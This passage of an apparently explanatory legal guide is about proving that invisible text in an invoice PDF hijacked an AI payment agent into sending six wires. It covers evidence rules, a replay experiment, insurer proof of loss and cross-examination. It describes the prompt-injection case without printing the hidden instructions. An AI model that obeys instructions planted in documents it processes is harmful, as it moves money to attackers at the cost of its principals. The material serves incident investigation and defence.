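Log matching should be readily admissible. The distributor also has a good case for admitting the replay, if its expert can show that the rebuilt input matches the log. The opponent might cite Yao and colleagues, who criticise methods that remove context and rerun the agent. Legitimate steps can also affect the harmful action, so these methods may misidentify harmless material as the cause. Removing the whole invoice would have this flaw, because the agent would then have nothing to pay. The distributor's investigator avoided it by replacing only the hidden text.

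Courts have experience with this kind of statistical evidence. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court required studies showing that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a factor multiplies a risk by R, then 1 − 1/R of the cases among those exposed would not have happened without it, and that share exceeds 50% when R exceeds 2. In the distributor's replay, the share was about 91% even at the unfavourable ends of the two confidence intervals, well above 50%. Criminal courts have no such numerical threshold.

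AI-based attribution would be the hardest to defend. An opponent could fairly point out that the system Liu and colleagues built chose the wrong source about one time in three. The strongest frontier model they compared it with did slightly worse, naming the right source for 60.4% of questions. Liu and colleagues also planned to release their code and data only after an initial review period, so an opposing expert could not test the system until then. An expert can still use such a tool to find a suspicious passage, then prove the connection through the log and the replay.

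The Constitution also limits forensic testimony in criminal trials. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use one forensic expert to convey an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis for the expert's opinion. If the attacker goes to trial, the person who ran the replay should be available to testify.

### Proposed Rule 707

A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by having a technician hand over an AI tool's printout without calling an expert. The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. Under the version published in August 2025, machine output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements.

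Judge Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* adds that some worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants, while the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered such evidence.

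In May 2026, the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. Under the draft note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. But the committee did not publish the new draft for comment. It planned to hear from technology specialists in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

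If the distributor calls an expert, the delay does it little harm, because Rule 702 applies anyway. Even under Rule 707, a plain list of tool calls would probably not count as expert opinion, though the agent's explanation of why it paid might.

### England and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a little evidence is enough to rebut the presumption. The party relying on the computer's record must then prove that its source was reliable, and in a criminal trial must prove this to the criminal standard.

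Defendants have found the presumption hard to rebut. Until 2000, Parliament required proof that a computer was operating properly before a criminal court could rely on its records. That year, the Post Office began prosecuting branch managers over shortfalls shown by its accounting system, Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions by 2015. Because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked, the managers were left to show that it was faulty, which they could not do. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

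In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* opened a review of the presumption, and the consultation closed that April. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. An agent's log contains both, since the harness records the time of each tool call and the model generates the reasoning beside it.

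The distributor's own case could weaken the presumption. The distributor is claiming that the agent did something it should not have done, so an opponent can ask why anyone should trust the agent's log. The distributor should answer that a separate program wrote the log and that the bank's records match it.

English criminal courts apply a further rule to the agent's reasoning. If a machine's account of a fact depends on information from a person, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate. Civil courts admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it.

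### What the insurer asks for

An insurer usually requires a *proof of loss*, a signed and often sworn statement of what the policyholder lost and how. Policies set their own deadlines, commonly a few months after discovery. The distributor's package should contain:

- *The amount.* Bank statements show $288,000 leaving and $90,000 returning. Bills support the $340,000 in response costs, and each should say whether the work concerned the leak or the theft, because different limits may apply.
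- *A timeline.* It runs from the arrival of the invoice to the last recall request, with a record behind each entry.
- *A cause report.* It explains how the money and the records left, and separates what the investigators observed from what they inferred.
- *Evidence of controls.* For every control that the distributor declared in its application, the insurer will want a record showing that it was running that day, such as sign-in logs for multi-factor authentication or notes of calls to suppliers.

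The last item is the most dangerous. If staff phoned suppliers about new bank details but the agent paid new accounts without a call, the distributor should say so. It can still argue about what the application question meant, but it can lose the whole claim if it makes a false sworn statement.

California's rules generally give an insurer 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or reject the claim, although the insurer can take longer if it explains in writing why it needs more time.

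### One report, two readers

The report on the cause of the hijack that persuades the insurer may also help the people suing over the leak. If it states that nobody had to approve the wire transfers or the email, that supports the argument that the loss was direct, but the people suing can quote it as proof of careless security.

The distributor's reports need to be consistent with each other, because a court may order it to produce them all. It can limit the factual report to statements such as "The agent could send email to any address", which the settings will prove anyway. An opinion about fault, such as "Management should have restricted email months ago", belongs in advice from the distributor's lawyers. Giving that advice to the insurer could end its confidentiality, because courts disagree about whether an insurer that may still refuse to pay shares the policyholder's legal interests.

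The distributor should not delay repairs, such as restricting the agent's email, because under Rule 407 a claimant cannot use later safety improvements to prove negligence. However, many courts do not extend that protection to the investigation report.

### A weak and a strong version of one finding

Suppose the investigators conclude that the hidden text in the invoice caused the six wires. A weak report might put it this way:

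> Our forensic AI, which is 94% accurate, confirmed that the invoice hacked the agent. The agent later admitted this. The hidden text therefore caused the six wires.

The 94% is a success rate on a benchmark, not the probability that the conclusion is right in this case. The model wrote the admission afterwards. Nothing rules out a model error or a stolen key, and a reader cannot check any of it.

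A stronger version, assuming that the records support each sentence, would be:

> The PDF attached to the invoice email contains invisible text with instructions to pay the accounts that received the six wires. The agent opened the file before ordering the first wire, and those account numbers appear nowhere earlier in its log. Its six payment calls match the bank's records in time, amount and account. Using the same model version and settings, the investigators ran the agent 50 times with the hidden text and 50 times with neutral text in its place. It tried to send the wires in 46 runs with the hidden text and in none without it, a difference of 92 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 79 to 97). In their opinion, the hidden text more likely than not caused the six wires. They did not test what caused the data leak and do not know who wrote the text.

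The report should attach the file hashes, the relevant log lines and the results of all 100 runs. Its final sentence makes the finding more credible because a lawyer cannot then embarrass the expert by exposing a claim the test didn't support.

### Cross-examination

| Attack | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Your staff could have edited the log." | Hashes from the first day, the custody record, and matching records at the bank and the mail server |
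| "The log is incomplete." | Separate database and email logs, and a test showing that the system records such actions |
| "You tested a different model." | The vendor's written confirmation of the version, or a frank statement that the test used a substitute |
| "You kept running it until it did what you wanted." | A plan written before the first run, and the results of every run |
| "Your fake bank isn't a real bank." | The dummy tools returned the saved results, and the agent chose to pay before any bank replied |
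| "The agent might have made this mistake anyway." | No wires in 50 runs with neutral text |
| "An AI wrote your conclusion." | The tool only suggested where to look, and the expert checked the log and ran the replay |
| "The real cause was your $50,000 limit." | Under the same limit, the agent sent no wires without the hidden text |

The last answer is only partly satisfying because a loss can have several legal causes. The expert should concede that a lower limit might have prevented the loss and leave the question of fault to the court.

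An opponent may also claim that the distributor fabricated the PDF with AI. The evidence committee is holding a draft rule in reserve for such accusations. The accuser would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the file was fabricated, and the distributor would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. Furman reports that the committee saw no urgent need for the rule, partly because only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues. The distributor's best protection is a copy it never controlled, such as one in the sending account or the supplier's mail system.
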